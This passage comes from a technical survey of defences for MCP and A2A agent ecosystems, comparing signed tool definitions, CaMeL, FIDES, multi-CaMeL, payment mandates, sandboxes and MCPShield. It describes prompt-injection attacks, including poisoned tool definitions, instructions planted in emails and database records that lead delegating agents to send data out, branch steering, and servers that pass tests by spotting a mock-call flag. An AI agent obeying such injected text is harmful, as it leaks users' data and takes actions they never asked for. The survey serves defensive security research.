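|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI | The tool's provider, or an identity service | Each version of a tool definition | The client, before showing the tool to the user or the model |
| AttestMCP | An authority run by a platform vendor | A certificate listing the MCP features a server may use | The client, on connection, with a further check on each message |
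| SEP-2809 | A signer whose key the host's operator has accepted | A statement of the server's identity and the sensitivity of data it may handle | The host, before the first tool call and again at each call |

### ETDI and signed definitions

Under *ETDI* (the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface), the provider signs the whole tool definition, including the description, schema, version number and required permissions. The client verifies the signature and compares the definition with the one the user last approved. It asks the user to approve the tool again if the version is new or if the text has changed under the same version number. If the server offers an older version, the host's policy determines whether to allow it.

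This adds proof of origin to pinning. An attacker who copies the travel company's booking tool can't produce the company's signature. But the client needs the company's public key first, as with signed agent cards, and the proposal doesn't specify whether that key ships with the host or comes from a registry or a certificate authority.

The ETDI preprint claims that ETDI stops tool poisoning, but it uses that term for one tool posing as another. ETDI doesn't stop a provider from signing a description that contains hidden instructions.

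ETDI can also miss changes to a tool's code. The preprint gives the example of a wallpaper tool that its provider later alters to upload financial documents, without changing the version number. To catch such changes, the signed definition can include a hash of the server's API contract, the formal description of its requests and responses. But the provider could still make the tool upload documents without changing the contract, and the client would not detect it.

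The June 2025 preprint links to demonstration code but reports no measurements of overhead or attack reduction. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft renewed in August 2026, also proposes signed definitions, along with signed messages and a cryptographic identity for each agent.

### AttestMCP and certified capabilities

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP in response to their attack measurements. Platform vendors such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains would each run a certificate authority and recognise one another's certificates. A commercial publisher would prove control of a domain, while an open-source publisher would prove control of a package store account and have its maintainer's identity verified.

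The "capabilities" listed in the sample certificate are broad MCP features, `resources` and `tools`, rather than specific permissions. The certificate would let the weather service offer tools, but wouldn't limit those tools to weather.

After the client checks the certificate, each message includes a timestamp, a random value and a code computed with a secret key. The client rejects any message that is more than 30 seconds old or repeats a random value it has already seen. This stops an outsider from altering or replaying the server's messages. AttestMCP also labels sampling requests with the server they came from and prompts the user before data moves between servers.

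Maloyan and Namiot repeated their attacks with AttestMCP added to the client. The overall success rate fell from 52.8 to 12.4 percent. The rate for instructions in retrieved content fell from 47.8 to 18.4 percent, and the rate for manipulated tool responses from 52.1 to 14.2 percent. AttestMCP added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 with stored certificate checks. A user wouldn't notice this beside a model's response time of half a second or more.

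The drop can't be attributed to certificates alone, because the researchers tested all the parts together. A certificate doesn't change the text of a stranger's email that an honest mail server returns. Limits on data flow between servers may account for much of the improvement. The researchers also assumed that users were attentive, and part of the gain came from blocking attacks that use sampling, a feature the project has since deprecated.

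AttestMCP remains a research design. Maloyan and Namiot recommended it for a future version of MCP, but they haven't formally verified it or tested it against attackers who try to bypass it.

### SEP-2809 and admission to a host

In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) describes how his company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server without giving the model every tool that server offers. He proposes letting a server publish a signed document at a fixed web path. The host's operator keeps a trust root, which lists the signing keys the operator accepts and the highest level of data each key may be used to attest.

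Suppose a hospital's assistant needs to send patient data to a records server. The host fetches the server's document and checks it in this order:

1. The document is readable and declares that it belongs to an MCP server.
2. It contains a signature and identifies the signing key.
3. The key is in the hospital's trust root.
4. The key hasn't expired.
5. The hospital accepts this key for the level the document claims.
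6. The signature matches the document.
7. The claimed level is high enough for patient data.
8. If the document lists web hosts, the server is on one of them.

In strict mode, the host refuses the server at the first failure, while in permissive mode it warns and leaves the decision open. Even after admitting a server, the host allows only the tools on its list for that server and blocks calls to any others before they reach the network.

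Google doesn't publish such a document for Gmail, so Enclawed's software skips the eight checks and relies on its own signed connector, which contains the list of permitted tools. Gmail is the case that prompted the design, and there Enclawed vouches for Google's server and the protection comes mainly from the tool list.

All 48 of Metere's automated tests passed. A language model also generated 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list and 14,378 forged documents, and the software rejected every one. The software should reject these inputs however many are tried, because it accepts only exact names and valid signatures. The tests are useful for finding bugs, and a separate set of attack inputs exposed one that let a valid document work on the wrong web host. But they don't measure how much the design would reduce attacks on working agents, and the preprint doesn't report the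 overhead.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* listed SEP-2809 as a draft in the summer of 2026. The protocol's July revision has already made one part of the draft obsolete, because servers can no longer deliver the document in an opening handshake, though they can still deliver it over the web.

### Which claims the proposals reach

| | Who published it | Unaltered | Reviewed | Behaves as described |
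|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official Registry | Yes, by account or domain | Metadata, and MCPB packages if the client checks the hash | No | No |
| ETDI | Yes, if the client has the right key | The definition, but not the code | Only by the user who approves it | No |
| AttestMCP | Yes, by domain or package account | Messages in transit | Identity only | No |
| SEP-2809 | Yes, for signers the operator accepts | The signed document | No review required | No |

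SEP-2809's document has an optional field where the publisher states how far it has verified the server, for example "tested". None of the eight checks uses this field.

Hardware could extend the claim about alteration to a remote server's code. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and issue a signed report identifying it. A client can check this report before sending private data, as Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) explain in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. If a reviewer had approved the weather service's code and published its fingerprint, the employee's assistant could confirm that the operator was running that version. This would support three of the claims at once, but the code could still pass on a false forecast from its data supplier. Forough and colleagues also find no established framework that combines such protections for agents.

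### What older systems suggest

Web certificates show the limits of proving identity. Most certificate authorities confirm only that an applicant controls a domain. As Metere observes, a malicious domain can still have a valid certificate. Certificates make it hard to impersonate a bank's domain, but they don't screen out fraudulent shops, and signing MCP servers would have the same limit.

Apple and Google also review apps before publishing them in their stores, and can withdraw them later. In 2013, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology got an app through Apple's review and then triggered hidden behaviour in it remotely. Review can catch what is visible at the time, but an author can get around it by changing the program later. This is easier with remote MCP servers, because their operators don't have to send the new code to anyone.

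### Keys, small publishers and control of the root

Signatures make the private key a new target. A thief who steals the mail server developer's key can sign definitions that clients accept as genuine. AttestMCP's sample certificate lasts a year, so its authorities need a way to cancel it early. Maloyan and Namiot propose cancelling certificates within four hours in an emergency, with clients checking for cancellations every hour. A stolen key could still work for about five hours after an authority learned of the theft, if volunteers and vendors met the target. ETDI's variant with an identity service can also withdraw credentials. SEP-2809 has no such system yet, and because the host locks its trust root at startup, an operator would probably have to restart the host to remove a stolen key.

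Managing keys is also extra work for people who may be publishing a server as a hobby. The Model Context Protocol publishing guide warns that the encryption software built into macOS can't create the default type of key, and that publishers who log in interactively can't currently publish under an organisation's name. These obstacles are small, but each discourages some publishers. Requiring verified identity would also exclude developers who want to stay anonymous.

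Proving control of a GitHub account takes little effort, and users gain little from optional signatures. Maloyan and Namiot expect that if most servers remain unsigned, people will choose the permissive mode and lose the benefit of signing. To avoid this, hosts would have to block unsigned servers, including thousands of honest ones. A company can do without those servers more easily than a person looking for an unusual tool.

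Whoever controls the root of trust also gains power over competitors. Under AttestMCP, vendors of AI assistants would decide whose servers get certificates, and some of these vendors publish servers too. A vendor could delay a rival's certificate and cite security. A single central authority would be simpler to run, but it would concentrate this power further and create a single point of failure. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's domains, and browser makers had to stop trusting the company altogether.

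SEP-2809 avoids a central authority by letting each operator choose which keys to accept. Metere argues that the MCP project should still standardise the document, so that publishers don't have to write a different one for each vendor. That would save work, but his claim that any host could then check whether a server is attested is only partly right, because two hosts with different trust roots can read the same document and reach opposite conclusions. Individual users are also unlikely to know which keys to accept, so they would probably use the list that came with their assistant, and the assistant's vendor would again decide which servers count as trusted.

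Vendors could limit that power by publishing their criteria, letting users add keys, and keeping identity checks separate from judgements about quality. The MCP project hasn't chosen a model. Its security group's agenda includes the open question of whether supply-chain integrity belongs in the protocol, the Registry or a companion standard.

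## Designs that limit what a dishonest server or agent can do

A signature can show who publishes the weather service, but not what its operator will do next month. Host developers can plan for this by assuming that some connected party is hostile, without needing to know which one, and limiting what that party could do. Banks do something similar when they require a second signature on large withdrawals, a rule that works whether or not the cashier is honest.

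### Planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. It never receives what the tools return. The quarantined model extracts values such as dates from emails and forecasts, but it can't call tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

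Willison proposed the two models in 2023. CaMeL adds tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these tags record where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks them against a policy before each call.

The table runs the employee's Lisbon request through this design.

| Step in the plan | What could go wrong | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the mailbox for the meeting | A stranger's email tells the assistant to forward her correspondence | The privileged model never reads the email, and the plan has no forwarding step |
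| 2. Have the quarantined model extract the date | The same email gives a false date | The plan continues with the false date |
| 3. Call `get_weather` with "Lisbon" | The operator returns instructions in place of a forecast | The interpreter stores them as text, and no extra call follows |
| 4. Send her name and the date to the travel agent | The date came from a client's email, and the travel company isn't among its permitted readers | The interpreter blocks the call, unless the policy lets her approve it |

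The employee's correspondence stays in the mailbox at step 1 even if the email fools the model that reads it, because that model can't choose an action. The false date gets through because hostile text can still supply wrong values for steps already in the plan. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an attacker's words can also reach the employee in a summary, and she may act on them herself.

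Step 4 shows why the design costs users something. Nobody has attacked anything there, but the policy still stops a booking she wants.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate as 67 percent. CaMeL lost more task performance when Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With policy checks on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs (37.5 percent). Turning the checks off roughly doubled the number of completed runs but let some attacks succeed. Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, and some of their CaMeL runs under attack did not finish.

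Two of the successful attacks exploited a task where the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a loop that would carry out whatever steps the file listed, which gave the file's author control of the tools. A request such as "do what the client asks in her last email" could lead to the same kind of plan.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model choose one step at a time instead of requiring a complete plan in advance. It hides any tool result that would make the model's context less trusted. The model sees only the name of a variable holding the result, which it can pass to another tool.

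FIDES gives every piece of data a label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and lists its permitted readers. If the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people permitted to read both may read it. For example, if one email is for the employee and her client and another is for the employee and her manager, only the employee may read a summary of both. FIDES can then enforce two rules in ordinary code. It allows a consequential action only if untrusted text played no part in choosing it, and it allows data to go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

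Some tasks depend on what an email contains. To find out whether someone has asked for a meeting, the planner can have a quarantined model answer yes or no. A policy may let the planner see that answer, since a single bit is unlikely to carry an instruction.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner without policy checks, 21 against FIDES without them, and none against FIDES with them. Costa and colleagues reached zero after reviewing three cases that the benchmark had counted as successes. They also labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but the developer of a real host couldn't know beforehand which fields attacks would use.

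| AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o, no attack | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner that also has the checks on. Compared with an unprotected planner, average completion across the four groups falls from 84 to 50 percent, though better models lose less. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES beat the checked basic planner by 16 percent.

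### Tool definitions count as trusted

Both designs have a weakness that is serious in an open ecosystem. The planning model has to read tool definitions to choose tools, and Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that these definitions are trustworthy. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also treats tool descriptions as trusted information that may shape a plan. The operator who poisons the definition of `get_weather` therefore gets text into the one context that these designs are meant to keep free of untrusted content.

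Suppose the new definition adds a parameter for the user's recent messages, and the privileged model writes a plan that fills it with her email. The interpreter can still block the call if the host's policy doesn't allow the weather service to read her email. Garby and colleagues prove this more generally for LLMbda, the programming language they designed for agents. Even if an attacker completely controls the planning model, its plan has to comply with the policy, provided the plan can't override labels and developers have labelled the data correctly.

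A host still needs to pin definitions, because a poisoned definition can produce a harmful plan, such as deleting mail, that breaks no data rule. If policies block too many tasks, developers can turn them off and keep only the split between the two models, but they then lose the part of the design that works against poisoned definitions.

### Successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues examined what happens when one CaMeL agent delegates to another. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records. The researchers had planted an instruction among them to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treated the message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the data out. All three agents ran CaMeL, and each followed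 its own plan.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives a delegated task separate fields for instructions and data. The coordinating agent writes "send the provided content to the provided recipient" in the instruction field and puts the summary in the data field, which the other agent's planner can't read. The interpreter blocks any call whose instructions depend on a tool's output.

The researchers tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so the benchmark can't measure what the design adds for the strongest models. The effect on task completion was clearer on another benchmark, without attacks, where running CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the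 two strongest models. The separate data field lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively.

An A2A client could use the same idea, since A2A messages can carry structured data as well as text. But the employee's assistant can't check whether the travel agent keeps that data away from its planner, because the agent's workings are hidden. The separation is therefore most useful among agents run by one company. With a stranger's agent, the assistant can at least treat the reply as untrusted data.

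*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it must write branches in advance for everything that might appear. These plans average 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 in AgentDojo. The design retains up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. It is also vulnerable to what the paper calls branch steering. If a plan includes a step to close any cookie notice, an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and get the agent to click it.

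Branch steering can also happen without a screen. If the employee says "fly if the weather is good, otherwise take the train", the operator of the weather service decides how she travels. But the operator can only choose between two outcomes she has accepted, which gives it much less power than controlling the assistant would.

Garby and colleagues worked on making the guarantee reliable. They show that CaMeL can leak a secret when the program skips a branch that depends on it. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if such a branch changes it, but not if the branch is skipped, so the unchanged variable can reveal the secret. Their agent runs on an interpreter with machine-checked security proofs. On the banking tasks, it completed about twice as many runs as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make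 whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent could comply because its plan is allowed to mark untrusted data as acceptable, and an over-permissive planner could also misuse this permission.

### What the protocol would have to carry

A host that plans before reading any tool output needs to know the output's exact format in advance, because the plan has to specify how to process it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add complete output formats to every tool description in their benchmarks. MCP has a field for this, `outputSchema`, but doesn't require servers to fill it in.

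The host also needs labels for the data. SEP-1913, a proposal from GitHub and OpenAI, would add trust and sensitivity annotations to the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's maintainers listed it as a draft in March 2026. The charter that the protocol's security group adopted in June lists the proposal as shared with the tool annotations group. The annotations group has not yet decided whether labels belong on a tool's responses as well as its definition. One label per tool would be too coarse for the employee's mail server, because its search returns messages from both colleagues and strangers.

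A dishonest server can falsify these labels, just as it can the existing annotations. The maintainers' post distinguishes hints, which stay useful when some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which have to be true. It assigns contracts to the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. By this definition, a label that determines whether the assistant may send mail is a contract. The security group's agenda still lists "hints or contracts" as an open question.

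A host can avoid depending on the server by assigning the labels itself. For example, it can treat everything from a weather service as untrusted, whatever the server claims, and accept detailed labels only from the company's own mail server. It could also accept labels from an unknown server when they add restrictions, because the worst a dishonest operator could do with such labels is block some of the user's requests.

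Something then has to enforce the labels. The Model Context Protocol charter names interceptors as the primary enforcement point for runtime security decisions, and the project has a working group on them. An interceptor is a component that examines messages between client and server and can change or block them. A company could use one to stop calls to outside servers once a session has opened the mailbox. But an interceptor that has access only to the messages can't determine whether "Lisbon" came from the employee or from an email. The host has to track that and pass it to the interceptor. An interceptor run by the weather service's operator would not protect the employee.

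### Consent that other parties can verify

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, works alongside A2A and MCP and includes evidence of the user's consent in the transaction. The user signs a mandate, a statement of what she agrees to buy, and the merchant and payment provider can check her signature. Suppose the employee's assistant finds a flight to Lisbon for €240. She sees the flight and price on a device that holds her key, then signs them. If the travel agent tries to charge €400, the payment provider can see that the amount doesn't match and refuse the charge.

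A user's signature on a flight booking proves that someone with her key approved those exact terms, as long as her assistant can't use the key without asking her. It doesn't prove that she read the terms, that the device displayed them correctly, or that the travel agent will provide the flight.

If the user will be absent, she signs a mandate beforehand that sets limits on what the agent can buy later. For example, she might authorize a flight on 12 May for at most €300. The payment provider can check the date and the price, but not a condition such as "at a convenient time". A dishonest seller who learns the limit can charge €299 for a €180 ticket without breaking the mandate. She has consented to a maximum loss, so her protection depends on how tightly she set the terms.

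Signed mandates could also work for other actions that have a few exact terms and an honest party able to refuse. The company's mail server could require the employee's signature over the recipient and a fingerprint of the text before it sends mail to an outsider. If an email tricked the assistant into writing to an outsider, the server would refuse to send the message unless the employee had signed it. A signature wouldn't stop the weather service from selling her destination, because the service itself would have to check the mandate it was breaking.

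With payments, banks and merchants have a reason to insist on evidence because they lose money in disputes. Few server operators suffer a similar loss when an assistant sends the wrong email. Signing every call would also bring back the problem of too many prompts, so signatures suit purchases, publication and deletion better than searches.

### Sandboxes for local servers

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a local server can do. If the weather service runs on the employee's laptop, the host can restrict it to an empty folder and let it connect only to its forecast provider. A malicious update then can't read her files, even if nobody notices the update.

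Measurements are scarce. Forough and colleagues cite an evaluation in which more than 75 percent of hostile shell commands succeeded against agents without runtime isolation. They give no matching figure for isolated agents, so readers cannot tell from this figure how much a sandbox reduces the success rate.

Tallam and Miller recommend combining sandboxes with checks on individual calls, like CaMeL's, because a sandbox can't prevent misuse of the access it grants. A software sandbox doesn't protect against whoever controls the machine. Forough and colleagues note that a cloud provider with access to the layer below the operating system can read everything inside. A remote server runs on its operator's machine, so no sandbox that the employee's host sets up can contain it.

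### Trust that changes with behaviour

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose MCPShield, a host-side layer that adjusts the level of trust given to a server as evidence comes in. (Acharya and Gupta gave their unbuilt architecture the same name.) Before a server is used, MCPShield calls the server's tools with made-up arguments, and a language model judges whether the results fit the tools' descriptions. MCPShield then runs real calls in a guarded environment that blocks access to files and addresses outside a permitted list. It also periodically compares the server's recent behaviour with its early behaviour.

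Zhou and colleagues tested this design with six models against 76 malicious servers. On average, agents withstood 10.05 percent of the attacks without it and 95.30 percent with it. Testing beforehand caught most attacks in several of the test sets, but was less effective when a server changed its behaviour after approval. In those cases, the guarded runs caught 35 to 58 percent of attacks, depending on the model, more than either of the other stages for five of the six models. This is some of the best available evidence for containment, although a model's judgement of the recorded events also contributed to the results.

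MCPShield sends its trial calls with a flag that marks them as mock calls. If the server can read the flag, a hostile operator can program it to pass the tests by behaving well whenever the flag is present.

MCPShield also rejects some honest servers. The average rate ranged from 2.4 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 29.4 percent with Qwen3-235B, so the paper's claim of low denial rates seems doubtful for some models. If 10 of 1,000 public servers were malicious, MCPShield would catch nine or ten of them and reject about 114 honest ones, at the average rates across the six models. More than nine in ten rejected servers would then be honest. The trial calls use roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a server's normal use, though the overhead per call falls if the host keeps using the server. The design also assumes that the host can observe what the server does on the machine, so Zhou and colleagues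 tested only servers that users run themselves.

### What each design removes and what it leaves

| Design | Presumption it removes | What it still trusts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The model will ignore instructions in emails and tool results | Tool definitions, the interpreter, and correct tags and policies | About half the completed banking runs, with policies on |
| FIDES | The same | Tool definitions and accurate labels | Average completion falls from 84 to 50 percent with GPT-4o |
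| Multi-CaMeL | Agents that are secure alone stay secure when they delegate | Every agent in the chain to follow the same design | 3.2 percentage points beyond CaMeL's own cost |
| Labels assigned by the host, enforced by interceptors | Servers label their own data honestly | Whoever sets the labels and runs the interceptor | Setup work, and some harmless tasks blocked |
| Signed mandates | The host reports the user's consent truthfully | The signing device, the user's attention, and a party that refuses unsigned requests | One more decision for each action, or looser limits set in advance |
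| Sandbox | A local server leaves the user's other files alone | The operating system and the sandbox's settings | Configuration work, and no protection for remote servers |
| MCPShield | A server that has behaved well will continue to | The judging model, and servers that can't recognise a test | 2 to 29 percent of honest servers rejected, plus extra tokens |
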